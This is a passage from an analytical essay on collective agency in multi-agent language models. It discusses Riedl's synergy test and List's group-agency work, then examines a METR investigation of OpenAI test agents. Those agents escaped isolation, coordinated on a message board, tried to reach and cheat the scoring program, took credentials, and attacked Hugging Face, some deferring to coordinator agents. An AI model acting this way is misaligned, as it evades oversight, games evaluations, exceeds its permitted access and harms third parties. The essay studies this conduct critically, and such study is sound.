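Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked whether a group can carry information beyond that of its individual members. Ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that always guess the same number as one another may never succeed. If the target is 505, for example, ten guesses of 50 total 500 and ten guesses of 51 total 510.

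Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality and life history, and some received these plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He then measured how well the group's current error predicts its next one, and subtracted how well each agent's guess predicts it:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

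*V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the next outcome depends on whether two tossed coins match. One coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so *S* is one bit. If ten agents all carry the same one bit, *S* is 1 − 10 = −9, so the score can be negative for a group whose members agree perfectly.

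After corrections for statistical bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions, and the combined test was highly significant. The evidence about any particular group is weak, however, because only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Telling agents to think about others made three agents' guesses jointly informative about the group's next error, but the best pair was about as informative as all three. The instruction did not significantly raise the groups' success rate.

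"Beyond its members" here means beyond each member individually. The group's error is the sum of the guesses minus the target, so anyone who knew the target and all ten guesses would know the error. The number of ants in a nest is similar, except that the ants sense the crowd themselves, while in the game the experimenter's program adds up the guesses and reports the result. In both cases the total affects what the members do next, but a thermostat's reading also affects what a heater does next.

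Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from such scores, because much simpler systems can have the same structure. Unlike Sasaki and Pratt, who studied ants, he also did not try to show that a group outperforms a lone agent. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless recommends this kind of test and uses his experiment as an example. Researchers often say that a successful group of agents is more than the sum of its parts, and the test makes that claim precise enough to be shown false. But a group could pass the test without having any state that represents something.

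### Copies of one model

Honeybee scouts inspect sites separately, which keeps their errors partly independent. Copies of one language model have the same training, so they are likely to misread the same evidence in the same way. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two copies removes a quarter of the variance, but averaging a thousand removes only about half, according to the variance formula for random forests.

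According to *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, a group whose members each hold one belief can represent a whole distribution of beliefs. In a flock of pigeons, for example, the share of birds favouring each direction can reflect how uncertain the way home is. When copies of a model give different answers, the spread may reflect only the randomness in how the model generates text. Giving the copies different things to inspect would help more than giving them different personalities, because different personalities would vary their answers without making them better informed.

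Shared errors also affect whether we should attribute a mistake to the group or to its members. The strongest case for a mistake by the colony itself was one in which ants crowded into a poor nest, though no ant had misjudged it by her own standard. If a thousand copies of an AI agent reach a false conclusion, each copy has probably reached it, so we don't need to attribute a further false belief to the group.

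### When the members are agents themselves

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) draws a parallel between organised groups and AI systems, since both can be non-human, goal-directed agents that affect the social world. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible moral agents and have limited rights. He adds that conscious AI systems might have a claim to stronger moral status, but he considers this very hypothetical.

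Responsibility matters because a machine might cause harm for which no human is fully to blame. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or somebody had agreed to take on its liability. The reply objects that the first requirement is too demanding, and that a liability agreement can fill the gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, offers such grounds for groups that are moral agents, and argues that their responsibility is more than the sum of their members'.

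A group of AI agents fits both sides of List's parallel, because each agent might meet his conditions for agency and so might the group. This makes the members' states a stronger rival to group aims as an explanation of the group's behaviour than they are in insects. A *Temnothorax* scout may remember a route and be ready to recruit, but a language-model agent can write a plan, work out what other agents want and weigh their aims against its own. If these states already explain what the group does, an observer gains little by also attributing an aim to the group.

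### Who wanted to attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, on computer-security tasks. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they joined. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning that agents wrote before they acted, and biologists have no comparable record for insect scouts.

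METR looked for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the tasks, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
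| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program it was working on reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The first motive was the main one for about 60% of the agents and the second for about 30%. An AI system did the tagging and METR did not have time to check it carefully, so these figures may be inaccurate. They also don't separate individual aims from collective ones. An agent could want to understand the scoring for the sake of its own result, the other agents' research, or both.

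METR credits the group with "large collective projects" to cheat the scoring, and says that the board achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. There is good evidence that the agents were organised. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing one another's plans. Before replacing a missing shared file, one agent waited for the file's "owner", looked for a precedent and announced a countdown. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

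Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. A group aim would explain this, but so would aims that individual agents had adopted through their own reasoning. One wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another went ahead after concluding that it had almost no chance of succeeding at its own task anyway, while a third judged the risk to its task too great and abandoned its experiment. Scouts don't weigh a swarm's purpose against their own in this way. The agents were more like the members of Pettit's human groups, who knowingly go along with what the group requires.

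The agents' talk of a "collective" is weak evidence that the collective was itself an agent. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. It found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and worried that the model had exaggerated their coordination. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases, so some of them may have helped out of a habit learned in training, regardless of what they wrote about their peers.

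METR also writes that "the board believed" the scoring program would read each transcript and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check. This false belief guided days of work, but it was held by the individual agents rather than by the board as a whole. They had taken it from a research paper about the tests and repeated it to one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one model. When hundreds of copies misread the same paper, they add almost nothing to the evidence from the first copy, unlike ants that inspect a nest separately.

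The board is a better example of information held by a group. A technical reset could return an agent's memory to an earlier state but leave its messages on the board. A later set of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced. The information could thus outlast any one agent's memory of it and guide newcomers, as a mark left by an ant can guide others after the ant has died. However, this does not show that the group has aims, because a library also holds information that its readers lack and has no aims.

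Looking at the group helps most in explaining why so many agents turned to Hugging Face when they did. Once an agent reported an early success, the share of the board's agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and many joined a line of work without much deliberation. These agents resembled the copying scouts in List, Elsholtz and Seeley's model, which join a dance without judging the site. An observer who knew only each agent's task would not have predicted the rush. But a rush can happen without a shared aim, and not every agent joined this one. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, and another limited what it was willing to do.

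The case that the group had an aim of its own would be stronger if the aim had survived a change of members. The agent that started the board handed its notes early on to a newcomer with more time left, which then organised hundreds of others. But the newcomer had the same task and might have formed the same aim by itself. Early on 12 July, all eleven main coordinators that METR identified had stopped running, and the attack faded. A large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same moment, so the fading doesn't show that the aim had been the coordinators' rather than the group's.
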